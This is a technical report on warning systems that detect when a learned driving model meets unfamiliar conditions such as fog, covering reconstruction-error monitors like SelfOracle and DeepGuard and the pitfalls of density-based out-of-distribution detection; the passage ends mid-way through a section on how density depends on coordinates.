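# Warning systems that alert a human when a learned model enters a hazardous or low-confidence situation

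## What is a warning system for a learned model?

A warning system for a learned model is a program that monitors the model as it runs and alerts a person when it may be about to fail. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. In a car, it may be a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. Robots and hospitals also use learned models, but most research on warnings concerns driving.

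A conventional part that breaks tends to stop working or send a fault code, but a learned model can fail without any outward sign. When a network meets a scene unlike its training data, it keeps producing output of the usual form. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained only on highway images, which will still output steering angles on a narrow city street. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) points out that training data are unlikely to cover every case a car will meet, and cites the 2018 death of a pedestrian whom an automated Uber vehicle had failed to detect and track correctly. The remedy it reviews is a second program, here called the monitor, which runs alongside the network and computes a warning score from the raw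 sensor data, the network's intermediate results, its final output, or some mixture of these.

### A car drives into fog

A neural network might steer a car by camera along a country road while the driver starts to look at other things. The network learned by imitation. Engineers recorded camera images along with a human driver's steering, then trained the network to predict the steering angle from the image. All the recordings were made in clear weather. When the car enters a fog bank, the lane markings fade and the network still produces steering angles several times a second, but they begin to wander.

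Stocco and colleagues built a monitor called SelfOracle to detect unfamiliar scenes, and tested it in a driving simulator. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal driving, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The warning score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original image and those of the rebuilt one. A single odd frame means little, so SelfOracle averages the score over several recent frames before comparing it with a threshold. To set the threshold, the designer decides how often a false alarm would be tolerable, such as one time in a hundred, and finds the score that frames from normal driving exceed that often.

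In one demonstration, a steering network from NVIDIA drove four laps of a track. SelfOracle's score stayed low in sunshine. In light rain, the score rose moderately and the car stopped keeping to the middle of the road. In heavy rain at night, the score passed the threshold and the car left the road. The full experiment covered 72 simulations, with three steering networks on three tracks in eight conditions of weather and light, including fog. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the cases in which the car crashed or left the road, up to six seconds ahead. No human driver took part, and the researchers computed the alarms afterwards from recorded images.

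In a real car, an alert then has to sound, and the driver has to look up, see the fog, realize that the car may no longer steer reliably, take the wheel and slow down. If the driver does nothing, the car uses its fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

The chain can break at five points: detection, timing, perception of the alert, understanding and action. Detection fails when the score stays under the threshold while the network is heading for a failure, as happened with the 23% of failures that SelfOracle did not anticipate. Timing fails when a correct alarm comes too late. At 30 miles an hour, the top speed in the simulator, a car travels about 80 metres in six seconds, the best-case warning time. Averaging the score over frames suppresses false alarms but also delays correct ones.

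The remaining failures happen on the human side. A driver looking at a phone will not see a dashboard light. A driver who hears the chime may mistake it for the seat-belt reminder, or may see clear road for the next hundred metres and conclude that the car is wrong. Even a driver who understands the warning needs time to find the wheel and pedals. Researchers have measured this time in many experiments. The driver must then steer well in the same fog that the network could not handle.

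A warning system averts a failure only if every step succeeds, so modest failure rates compound. Suppose that a monitor gives timely warning of 77% of failures, and that drivers notice 90% of the alerts, understand 90% of those they notice and act correctly on 90% of those they understand. The driver figures are invented, but with them the system would avert only about 56% of failures (0.77 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A fallback triggered by the same alarm can help when the driver does not respond, but not when the monitor misses the failure.

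### Unfamiliar inputs and how to score them

The training distribution is which kinds of scene occur in the training data, and how often. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike that data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how such inputs arise. One cause is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. The paper's examples include more fog than the designers anticipated. Fog changes the images a car receives, but the car should still steer around a bend in much the same way as in sunshine.

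Their review also separates several reasons why a model may be unreliable on an input, using a traffic-sign detector as an example. A car built for the European market may encounter a Chinese sign, which its makers did not design it to handle. It may encounter a European sign so rare that only a few training images show it. Or it may encounter a sign that was in the training data but that the detector never learned properly. This last case is difficult for the monitors discussed here, because a monitor that has learned what the training images look like may not flag the sign, even though the detector will fail on it.

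To judge whether an input is unfamiliar, a monitor needs some representation of familiar inputs. A generative model can provide this because it learns the distribution of its training data. It can then score new inputs, produce new samples, or both. One possible score is the density, p(x), which is the value that the model's probability density function gives to the input x. Density measures how concentrated the model's probability is around x. It is different from the probability of x itself, which is practically zero for any one exact image.

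A toy monitor, for example, might measure only the contrast of each camera frame. If contrast in normal driving follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, a foggy frame with a contrast of 30 lies four standard deviations below the mean. Its density is e⁻⁸ times the density at the peak, or about one three-thousandth, so an alarm set to sound below one hundredth of the peak would catch it. Density is much harder to interpret for whole images because they have so many dimensions. In the SelfOracle experiments, each image given to the steering networks had 66 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, or 39,600 numbers.

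Generative models are one of many families of detectors. Hodge and colleagues also survey methods that measure the distance between a new input and the training data. Other methods use the working network's own confidence, often taken from its softmax layer, which turns raw scores into probabilities for each possible answer. Ensembles compare the answers of several networks. More recent detectors use foundation models, which are large networks with very broad training, and can check a camera image against a description in words, such as a clear and open road. The generative methods include autoencoders, variational autoencoders (which also model the probability distribution behind their codes) and normalising flows, which build a complicated distribution from a simple one through a series of learned transformations. Generative methods are appealing for driving because they can learn from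 normal operation alone, without labelled examples of everything that might go wrong. They also suit a network that steers, because its output is an angle, with no list of probabilities to inspect.

People judge alarms by the same few measures, whatever score triggers them. A false alarm is one that sounds when no failure or hazard is coming. A miss is a failure or hazard for which no alarm came in time. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and lead time is the time between the alarm and the point when it is too late to act. Stocco and colleagues required a lead time in their evaluation by counting an alarm only if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the crash.

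Their results for the NVIDIA network, with a variational autoencoder as monitor, show how much these measures can differ. In the runs with altered weather or light, 196 windows preceded a failure. At the looser of two thresholds, the monitor raised the alarm in 149 of them, a detection rate of 76%. It also raised 304 false alarms, so its precision was 33% (149 of 453), largely because safe windows outnumbered dangerous ones by more than ten to one. Conditions were abnormal during the false alarms too, but the car did not fail. Hodge and colleagues warn against treating an unfamiliar input as an unsafe one.

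### Three kinds of alert

A chime in a car may warn the driver about the model's own condition, a hazard around the car, or the driver's inattention. These warnings can sound alike, but they are based on different evidence and call for different responses.

Alerts about the model's condition tell the driver that the automation has become unreliable, whether or not there is danger ahead. Examples include Tesla's warnings of degraded camera visibility and several of the notices required by *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's approval rules for systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver supervises. Such a system must inform the driver of failures, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor, and of any "system boundary" that it detects. A boundary is a limit declared by the manufacturer, and the regulation's guidance lists fog and mist as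 candidates. When the car approaches a boundary that it can identify, the system must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not define in seconds. A manufacturer may also declare a boundary that the system cannot detect, if it satisfies the approval authority that this does not harm safety. Manufacturers can only declare boundaries they have thought of, and the case for a generative monitor is that it might respond to conditions that nobody listed.

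Hazard alerts concern things on the road, such as a stopped lorry or a pedestrian stepping out. The model may be working perfectly when one sounds, and it has to be working well enough to recognise the hazard. These alerts often come very late. UNECE defines the risk of an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid. For a car travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a stationary obstacle, that point comes about 18 metres away. An empty road in thick fog would justify only an alert about the model, while a lorry broken down in bright sunshine would justify only a hazard alert.

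Inattention alerts depend on sensors pointed at the driver. Under the same regulation, when a car is moving faster than 10 km/h, it must prompt the driver to look back at the road within five seconds of the driver looking away, and give a stronger warning within another three seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin its stopping procedure within ten seconds of the stronger warning. These limits allow up to 18 seconds between the driver looking away and the start of the stop. With SelfOracle's six seconds of warning, a car that had detected trouble with its own steering would not have time for the whole sequence, but the regulation allows the sequence to start at a later stage.

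This report covers alerts about the model and about hazards. It also discusses inattention alerts where they show how people respond to alarms, because drivers have had far more experience with these than with the other two kinds.

### Who must watch the road

How important an alert is depends partly on who was already supposed to be watching. The usual reference is SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels relevant to warnings are 2, 3 and 4.

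At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human remains the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes this as "You drive, you monitor". PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the SAE levels, adds that this holds even when the person's feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* says a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". Formally, then, a Level 2 alert is a back-up for a driver who has already seen the hazard. However, the levels describe the role that the design assigns to people, not what they do. A warning is most useful to a driver who neglects to watch the road, and SAE International notes that this person still has the role of driver.

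At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it operates, and the human must be available to take over on request. A missed alert is more serious at this level because the human is allowed to look away from the road and may not notice a problem without a takeover request. At Level 4 the system drives within a limited service area and needs no human driver. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore give the same alert two uses. At Level 3 it can hand control back to a person, and at Level 4 it can trigger a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to safety.

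In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for systems that handle the whole driving task, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says the rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. A car that needs one must check that the person is ready before transferring control, and must bring itself to a safe and controlled state if nobody responds. A parallel UN Regulation on the approval of such vehicles is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

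## Can a failed reconstruction reveal an unfamiliar scene?

A network that has learned to compress familiar images usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and engineers have used this to judge driving networks since the early 1990s. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) applied the idea to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a test vehicle from camera images. ALVINN learned a road from about three minutes of a person's driving. It still produced a steering direction on a different kind of road, and Pomerleau wanted to measure how much to trust that direction.

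### Pomerleau's reconstruction test

ALVINN took in an image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers, and its 30 output units indicated a steering direction. A much smaller layer of hidden units connected the input to the output. Because this layer had so little capacity, it came to encode features common in the training images, such as the position and angle of road edges and lane markers. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs, as large as the input image, and trained the network to use the same hidden units both to steer correctly and to reproduce the image.

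To compare the input image I with its reconstruction R, Pomerleau calculated their correlation coefficient:

ρ(I, R) = (mean(I·R) − mean(I) · mean(R)) / (σ_I · σ_R)

Here mean(I·R) is the average, over all pixels, of the product of the corresponding values in the two images, and σ is the standard deviation of the values in each image. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. A copy that is uniformly darker than the original still has a correlation of 1, so its error is 0. Pomerleau chose this measure because the brightness and contrast of the image and its copy could differ even on a familiar road.

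In the test, the vehicle travelled a quarter of a mile along a road that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The network had learned only the single-lane kind. Pomerleau compared the reconstruction error with the steering error, the difference between the curve the network chose and the one a person chose, and found a correlation of 0.92. The network rebuilt the image badly and steered wrongly both at a fork and on the two-lane stretch. This was a single short drive with one large change, so the high correlation partly reflects both errors jumping at the same place. It is weaker evidence that reconstruction error would track small steering mistakes on an ordinary road.

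The vehicle used the score to set its speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was accurate and slower when it was poor. If its map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in the error indicated that the vehicle had reached it. The computer could also run one network trained on single-lane roads alongside another trained on two-lane roads, and steer with whichever rebuilt the current image better. With this method the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles an hour. Pomerleau noted that the score could also reveal when none of the networks could handle the situation, which is when a warning system would need to alert a person.

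### Why compression exposes unfamiliar images

Suppose a network learns to reconstruct images from a camera with only two pixels, and in every training image both pixels have the same brightness, between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network can store only one number per image, so it learns to store the average brightness and fill both pixels with it. It reconstructs a familiar image such as (0.7, 0.7) exactly. It reconstructs an unfamiliar image that is bright on the left and dark on the right, (0.9, 0.1), as (0.5, 0.5). Each pixel is off by 0.4, so the mean squared error is 0.16.

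On a graph whose axes are the two brightness values, the familiar images lie on a diagonal line, and the network moves every image to the nearest point on that line. The reconstruction error measures how far the image moved. *MaRS* (2026), which presents a detector of unfamiliar inputs, also describes autoencoders as projecting inputs onto the surface where familiar data lie. For real images, this surface is curved and has many dimensions.

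Pomerleau cites a 1989 proof by Baldi and Hornik that an autoencoder with N linear hidden units learns the first N principal components of its training images, the directions in which those images vary most. These components give the best possible compression for images from the training distribution, but not for images from other distributions. ALVINN's hidden units were not linear, so the proof did not strictly apply to it.

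Detecting unfamiliar scenes by reconstruction error depends on a network with limited capacity and a narrow range of training images. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) illustrates both conditions with an autoencoder trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The autoencoder fails to reconstruct a picture of a shoe, and the large error exposes the picture as an outlier. But if the network had enough capacity to learn the identity function, which copies any input to the output, it would reconstruct the shoe as accurately as the digits and could not detect outliers.

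### From reconstruction error to alarm

SelfOracle, the monitor from the fog example, turns reconstruction error into an alarm. Its autoencoder is separate from the steering network, so engineers can attach it to any such network without changing it. To collect training images, Stocco and colleagues drove a simulated car by hand in normal conditions, ten laps on each of three tracks, and recorded 124,638 frames. If x′ is the autoencoder's copy of an image x, the score is

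d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

where W and H are the width and height of the image, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel. Unlike Pomerleau's correlation, this measure counts a uniform difference in brightness as an error.

The threshold is the score that normal frames exceed at the designer's chosen false-alarm rate, ε. Reading it directly from the recorded scores is unreliable because very high scores are rare in normal driving. Above the highest recorded score, the estimated false-alarm rate would be zero, which is too optimistic. Stocco and colleagues therefore fit a gamma distribution to the scores. This is a smooth curve for quantities that are always positive and have a long tail of high values. Its density at a score s is

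f(s) = β^α · s^(α−1) · e^(−βs) / Γ(α)

The shape α controls how tightly the scores cluster around their average, the rate β sets their scale, and Γ is a standard function that makes the total probability equal 1. The average score is α/β. A computer finds the values of α and β that make the recorded scores most probable. The threshold is then θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(s) is the probability of a score no higher than s.

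The simplest case is a gamma distribution with a shape of 1, where the probability that a score exceeds the threshold θ is e^(−θ/m) and m is the average score. If m is 0.01 and the designer accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the threshold is 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.069, nearly seven times the average. Real scores can cluster more tightly. For one variational autoencoder, Stocco and colleagues obtained a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, for an average of about 0.038. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the threshold would be about 0.065, only 1.7 times the average.

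These rates apply to single frames. At ten frames a second, a rate of 0.001 would produce a false alarm every 100 seconds on average without further filtering. SelfOracle reduces false alarms by averaging scores over recent frames, and the results changed little when the researchers varied the number of frames averaged between 4 and 15. The autoencoders took about 3 milliseconds per image, much less than the interval between frames.

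The argument for the gamma distribution is approximate. If the error at each pixel follows a bell curve of its own width, the sum of the squared errors is roughly gamma-distributed. Neighbouring pixels tend to have errors together, which weakens the approximation. In test runs under normal conditions, the variational monitor had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% against a target of 5%, and 0.2% against a target of 1%. Stocco and colleagues take such results as support for the fitted curve. However, the targets apply to single frames, while the test counted stretches of about three seconds.

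### How many failures SelfOracle caught

Nine of the 72 simulations used the normal conditions of the training data. The other 63 added rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, or combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather. The weather grew heavier and then lighter in a 60-second loop, so the car drove each part of a track in varying conditions.

Each window in the test was 30 frames long. A dangerous window, in which the monitor should raise an alarm, ended 50 frames before a crash or departure from the road, so an alarm that first sounded two seconds before a crash did not count as a correct warning. The researchers ignored the 60 frames after each failure, while the car recovered, and divided the rest of the driving into safe windows.

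The researchers compared four autoencoders and an LSTM, which predicts the current frame from the frames before it. The table gives their results, combined across the three steering networks. The "5% setting" and "1% setting" are the target false-alarm rates in normal driving, and the three middle columns refer to the 5% setting.

| Type of network | Failures caught, 5% setting | False alarms, normal driving | False alarms, altered conditions | Precision | Failures caught, 1% setting |
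|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77% | 4.6% | 12% | 28% | 56% |
| Simple autoencoder (one hidden layer) | 72% | 5.2% | 11% | 30% | 60% |
| Deep autoencoder (five layers) | 56% | 4.5% | 6% | 30% | 11% |
| LSTM | 10% | 0% | 1% | 31% | 4% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 4% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 19% | 0% |

In the best-known result, the variational autoencoder caught 77% of failures at the looser setting, with false alarms in 4.6% of normal windows. At the setting with a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 56%. In their 2019 preprint, Stocco and colleagues mixed the two settings, reporting the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. The published version of 2020 omits the 1% claim.

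The false-alarm rates in altered conditions may understate how often the alarm was on when the situation was safe. After a false alarm, the researchers excluded any further false alarms that followed directly, because in practice a response would already be under way. The window counts suggest that this rule excluded many windows. The convolutional monitor never sounded at the 1% setting, so it kept all 16,242 safe windows in altered conditions. The variational monitor at the 5% setting kept only 8,649. If the 7,593 missing windows were all continuing false alarms, its alarm was on during about 53% of the safe windows in altered conditions, compared with the 12% in the table.

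This affects how to read the claim of six seconds' warning. Stocco and colleagues were surprised that the monitors were almost as good at predicting failures further in advance. They suggest this was because the tracks always had a fairly high level of abnormal weather or darkness, which was designed to increase smoothly, and they advise caution about the result. A monitor that is in alarm for half of a rainy drive will often be in alarm six seconds before a crash, even if it has detected nothing about that crash. Monitors might give much less warning of a sudden hazard, such as glare at a tunnel exit.

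SelfOracle's autoencoder is separate from the steering network, so its score depends only on the images and not on how well that network can handle them. Of the three steering networks, Chauffeur drove best in altered conditions, with 121 dangerous windows against 196 and 209 for the others. The variational monitor still raised 392 false alarms with Chauffeur, more than with either of the others, and its precision fell to 20%. Pomerleau's version is more closely linked to the driving because the same hidden units produce both the steering and the reconstruction.

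### Later monitors built on the same idea

SelfOracle's designers left open what the car should do after an alarm. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used the same simulator and the same three steering networks, but connected the reconstruction error to a series of responses. Above an error of 0.05, the system first waits in case the disturbance passes. At 0.055 it gives the driver a lane-departure warning, and at 0.059 it slows the car. From 0.069, the range in which most collisions occurred, it makes an emergency stop and then hands control to the driver. The lane-departure warning could mislead, because the autoencoder measures how unfamiliar the image is, not where the car is in the lane.

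With a variational autoencoder at the 5% setting, DeepGuard predicted 80% to 93% of failures, depending on the steering network. Its responses, which combined a driver warning with automatic slowing and braking, then prevented 88% to 91% of the predicted failures, or roughly 71% to 85% of all failures. These figures do not show how much the warning contributed.

Hussain and colleagues report that DeepGuard outperformed SelfOracle, but they compared results from their own recordings with figures that Stocco and colleagues published in 2020, so the two monitors were not tested on the same crashes. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) has a similar problem. It compares its failure predictors, which are based on the image generator Stable Diffusion, with SelfOracle's 2020 results for the NVIDIA steering network. The best of them caught 72% of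 failures with a precision of 66%, while SelfOracle's variational autoencoder caught 55% with a precision of 37%.

Much of the apparent gain in precision comes from the mix of test cases. Both tests had 196 dangerous windows, but the Stable Diffusion test had 480 safe ones and the SelfOracle test had 3,142. If the newer predictor kept its 15% false-alarm rate on the SelfOracle mix, its precision would drop to about 23%. The comparison also used SelfOracle's stricter setting. At the looser setting, SelfOracle caught 76% of failures with a 13% false-alarm rate, slightly better than the newer predictor on both measures.

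A single error score cannot tell a driver what is wrong. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (2022) describes a monitor that also names the feature of the image that is probably responsible, such as rain or brightness. It examines the compressed code instead of the rebuilt picture. A variational autoencoder describes each image by a set of latent variables, and gives each variable a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises codes that stray from a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For one variable, the penalty is

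½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This quantity is zero when the variable follows the standard curve, and 4.5 when its mean moves to 3 and its standard deviation stays the same. It can also serve as a warning score.

In an ordinary variational autoencoder, each latent variable mixes information about several features. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1, which limits how much information the code can carry. If β is too high, the code holds too little information to be useful, but at a suitable value, some variables respond mainly to one feature each. The designers then use images with known amounts of rain, brightness and other features to find which variables respond to each feature. If the variable most sensitive to rain becomes abnormal, the monitor can report rain as the likely cause. This requires labels for the features in advance, and according to the paper, complete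 separation is extremely hard to achieve with real-world images.

The paper motivates this with a simulated car whose steering network had not been trained on heavy rain. In the rain, its steering became erratic and the car hit a side wall. If the monitor had identified rain as the cause, the car could have switched to a controller that used radar or lidar (distance sensing by laser) instead of the camera. A warning that specified "heavy rain" could also be more useful to a person than a general one, if the diagnosis was right.

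### When reconstruction error misleads

An autoencoder can rebuild an unfamiliar scene well and so give no warning. In the two-pixel camera example, the training images had brightness values between 0.4 and 0.8, and a night image of (0.05, 0.05) is far outside that range. But the network still returns a perfect copy by storing the average, 0.05, because the night image lies on the same diagonal line as the training images.

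*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct data that lie far from anything normal, and connects this theory to non-linear autoencoders through experiments on tabular data and real images. The paper concludes that the usual assumption that autoencoders reconstruct normal data more accurately than anomalies does not hold in general. SelfOracle's variational and simple autoencoders did catch most failures, but a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a scene is familiar.

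In the SelfOracle test, the convolutional autoencoder caught only 4% of failures at the looser setting, although this design is common for images because it preserves their spatial layout. Its score would rank a random dangerous window above a random safe one about 86% of the time, but the scores almost never rose above the threshold set from normal driving. The network may have rebuilt bad weather nearly as well as sunshine, so that the extra error from the weather was small compared with the ordinary variation between parts of the track.

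Fog is a particular concern because it removes detail. In the extreme case, thick fog turns the image a uniform grey, which a network could encode as a single number and reconstruct with little error. In DeepGuard's demonstration, the error did exceed the threshold in dense fog, so fog does not always produce a low score. A designer would have to test each autoencoder in fog.

Reconstruction error can also be high because of details that do not matter for driving. The squared-error score gives every pixel equal weight. If leaves and gravel fill half of an image and the reconstruction is wrong by 0.1 at each of those pixels, they add 0.005 to the score. If a pedestrian fills 1% of the image and the reconstruction is wrong by 0.5 there, the pedestrian adds only 0.0025. A road with unusual foliage could therefore set off the alarm while a small, important object did not. Pomerleau also worried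 that the network might steer less well if its hidden units had to encode every feature of an image. He found no such loss in the tests, but suggested using separate hidden units for steering and reconstruction if one appeared.

Rebuilding something more meaningful than pixels can reduce the influence of texture. *MaRS* trains an autoencoder to rebuild the features that a foundation model extracts from the input. It scores the errors with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each kind of error normally varies. An error of a kind that is common in familiar data counts for less than an equally large error of a rare kind.

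Even a well-designed score is not the probability that something is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and reward, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability, partly because powerful autoencoders can rebuild unfamiliar inputs. SelfOracle's gamma distribution does not solve this problem. If only 1% of normal frames exceed a certain score, a frame above that score does not necessarily have a 99% chance of being abnormal, because that chance also depends on how common abnormal frames are and how often they exceed that score.

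In a 2026 benchmark, researchers compared nine detectors for driving systems, including some based on reconstruction. They made simulated and real driving images unfamiliar by applying three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Detectors that measured an image's distance from the training data performed best overall, followed closely by those that estimated its density. Reconstruction-based detectors gave less consistent results, as did those based on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Both types were less reliable under attacks and complex changes.

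Measuring distance does not always work better, however. Stocco and colleagues had compared SelfOracle with their own version of DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures the distance between a new image and a sample of training images. DeepRoad caught 33% of failures at the looser setting, less than half as many as the variational autoencoder, and took about 45 milliseconds per image. But their version reduced each image to just three numbers before measuring the distance. Also, the 2026 benchmark tested how well detectors recognised altered images, whereas the SelfOracle experiment tested how well they predicted crashes.

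## Does low density mean an unfamiliar scene?

A monitor can also score an image by estimating its density, without rebuilding the image. Engineers train a generative model on normal driving. The monitor then computes log p(x) for each new camera image x and sounds an alarm when the result falls below a threshold, perhaps one that 95% of normal images exceed. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The idea seems sound because probabilities must add up to 1, so training that raises the density of normal images has to lower it somewhere else. Many researchers assumed that it would be lower for unfamiliar images.

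### How a model computes density

A normalising flow computes density exactly. It learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) with as many numbers as the image. Training pushes the codes of normal images towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, in which each number independently follows the standard bell curve. The log density of the image is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

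where p_z is the density of the simple distribution. The matrix ∂f/∂x, called the Jacobian, records how much each number in the code changes when each pixel value changes slightly. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks a tiny volume around x. Where f stretches image space, the same probability occupied a smaller volume before the stretch, so the density of the image is higher.

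For the monitor that measures only contrast, normal contrast has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so f(x) = (x − 50)/5 turns it into a standard bell curve, and the stretch factor is 1/5 everywhere. A foggy frame with a contrast of 30 has a code of −4 and a log density of −8.92 − 1.61 = −10.53. An average frame has a log density of −0.92 − 1.61 = −2.53. The difference is 8, as before.

Modeling images requires a much more flexible function that is still easy to invert. Many flows split the numbers into two halves, x₁ and x₂, leave x₁ alone, and replace x₂ with x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are neural networks. Because x₁ stays the same, a computer can recalculate s and t from it and undo the step. The log of the stretch factor is the sum of the outputs of s. A flow stacks many such steps and changes which numbers stay fixed from one step to the next.

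Continuous flows instead carry random noise x₀ gradually to an image x, along a velocity field that a network has learned. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the matching formula:

log p(x) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ Tr(J(t)) dt

Here p₀ is the Gaussian density of the noise, and J(t) is the Jacobian of the velocity field at time t. Its trace, Tr(J(t)), is the rate at which the flow expands volume. Expansion spreads probability out and lowers the density, so the formula subtracts the trace.

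A variational autoencoder provides only a lower bound on the log density:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The encoder's output for the image is q(z|x), a distribution over possible codes, and E is an average over codes drawn from it. The decoder gives p(x|z), the density of the image given a code, which is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z), the standard Gaussian. This term is the penalty described earlier for a single latent variable, summed over all the latent variables. The bound can be low because the density is low or because the bound is far below the true density.

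### House numbers outscore photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar images receive low density from Glow, a normalising flow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density of images from SVHN, which show house numbers from Google Street View. Density is usually reported in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log density of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits on average. A low-density alarm would therefore have rated the house numbers as more normal, on average, than the photographs.

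The same thing happened when the researchers trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, with 2.958 bits for the clothing and 1.833 for the digits. It also happened with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gave photographs a lower density.

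The highest densities of all went to blank images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Simple images seem to score well whether or not they resemble the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this with an approximation for two sets of images that have the same average:

difference in mean log density ≈ ½ · Tr[∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

The matrix ∇² log p(x₀) describes how the log density curves around the shared average x₀, while Σ_q and Σ_p measure how much the unfamiliar and familiar images vary. Near a peak the curvature is negative. House numbers vary less than photographs, so Σ_q − Σ_p is negative too, and the product is positive. For one type of flow, the researchers showed that the approximation gives the house numbers a higher density than the photographs whatever the model's weights are. They also raised the density of both image sets by moving the pixel values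 towards mid-grey.

Fog also makes a camera image greyer and less varied. A density monitor could therefore rate a foggy road as more familiar than the same road in sunshine, although this experiment did not include fog.

### The densest point is not a typical one

In many dimensions, the place where density is highest can be a place where samples almost never occur. A sample z from a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions consists of 1,000 random numbers. The square of each number averages 1, so the squared distance from the centre is about 1,000 and the distance is about √1000, or 31.6. The log density is

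log p(z) = −(1000/2) · log(2π) − ‖z‖²/2

where ‖z‖ is the distance from the centre. At the centre the last term is zero, and for a typical sample it is about −500. The centre therefore has a log density about 500 nats higher, where one nat is a factor of e ≈ 2.718. Yet a sample near the centre would need all 1,000 numbers to be close to zero at once. Among ordinary samples the log density varies by only about 22 nats, so the centre is far outside the normal range, but on the high side, where a low-density alarm does not look.

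Glow shows this effect only in part. Nalisnick and colleagues split its log density into the two terms of the flow formula. The codes of the house numbers had slightly lower density than those of the photographs, as one would hope, but the stretch term reversed the order. The researchers then built a version of Glow whose stretch term was the same for every image. The house numbers still had the higher density, so their codes in that version must have been closer to the centre.

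A more general account comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. If new images come from a distribution Q, their average log density under a model P is

−KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

The KL term lowers the score of images that differ from what the model has learned. H(Q) is the entropy of the new images, roughly how varied and unpredictable they are. Low entropy raises the score, and can raise it by more than the KL term lowers it.

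Even a model that has learned the exact density of normal data can assign higher density to unfamiliar data. Suppose that normal data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. The model's log density then averages −1.42 nats for normal data and −0.92 nats for unfamiliar data. Over 3,072 independent numbers, the difference adds up to about 1,500 nats.

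### Density depends on how the camera stores the image

Density also changes with the units or coordinates in which someone records a measurement. Suppose that a brightness reading x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and no reading is more unusual than another. If the camera stores y = x² instead, the density becomes

p(y) = 1 / (2√y)

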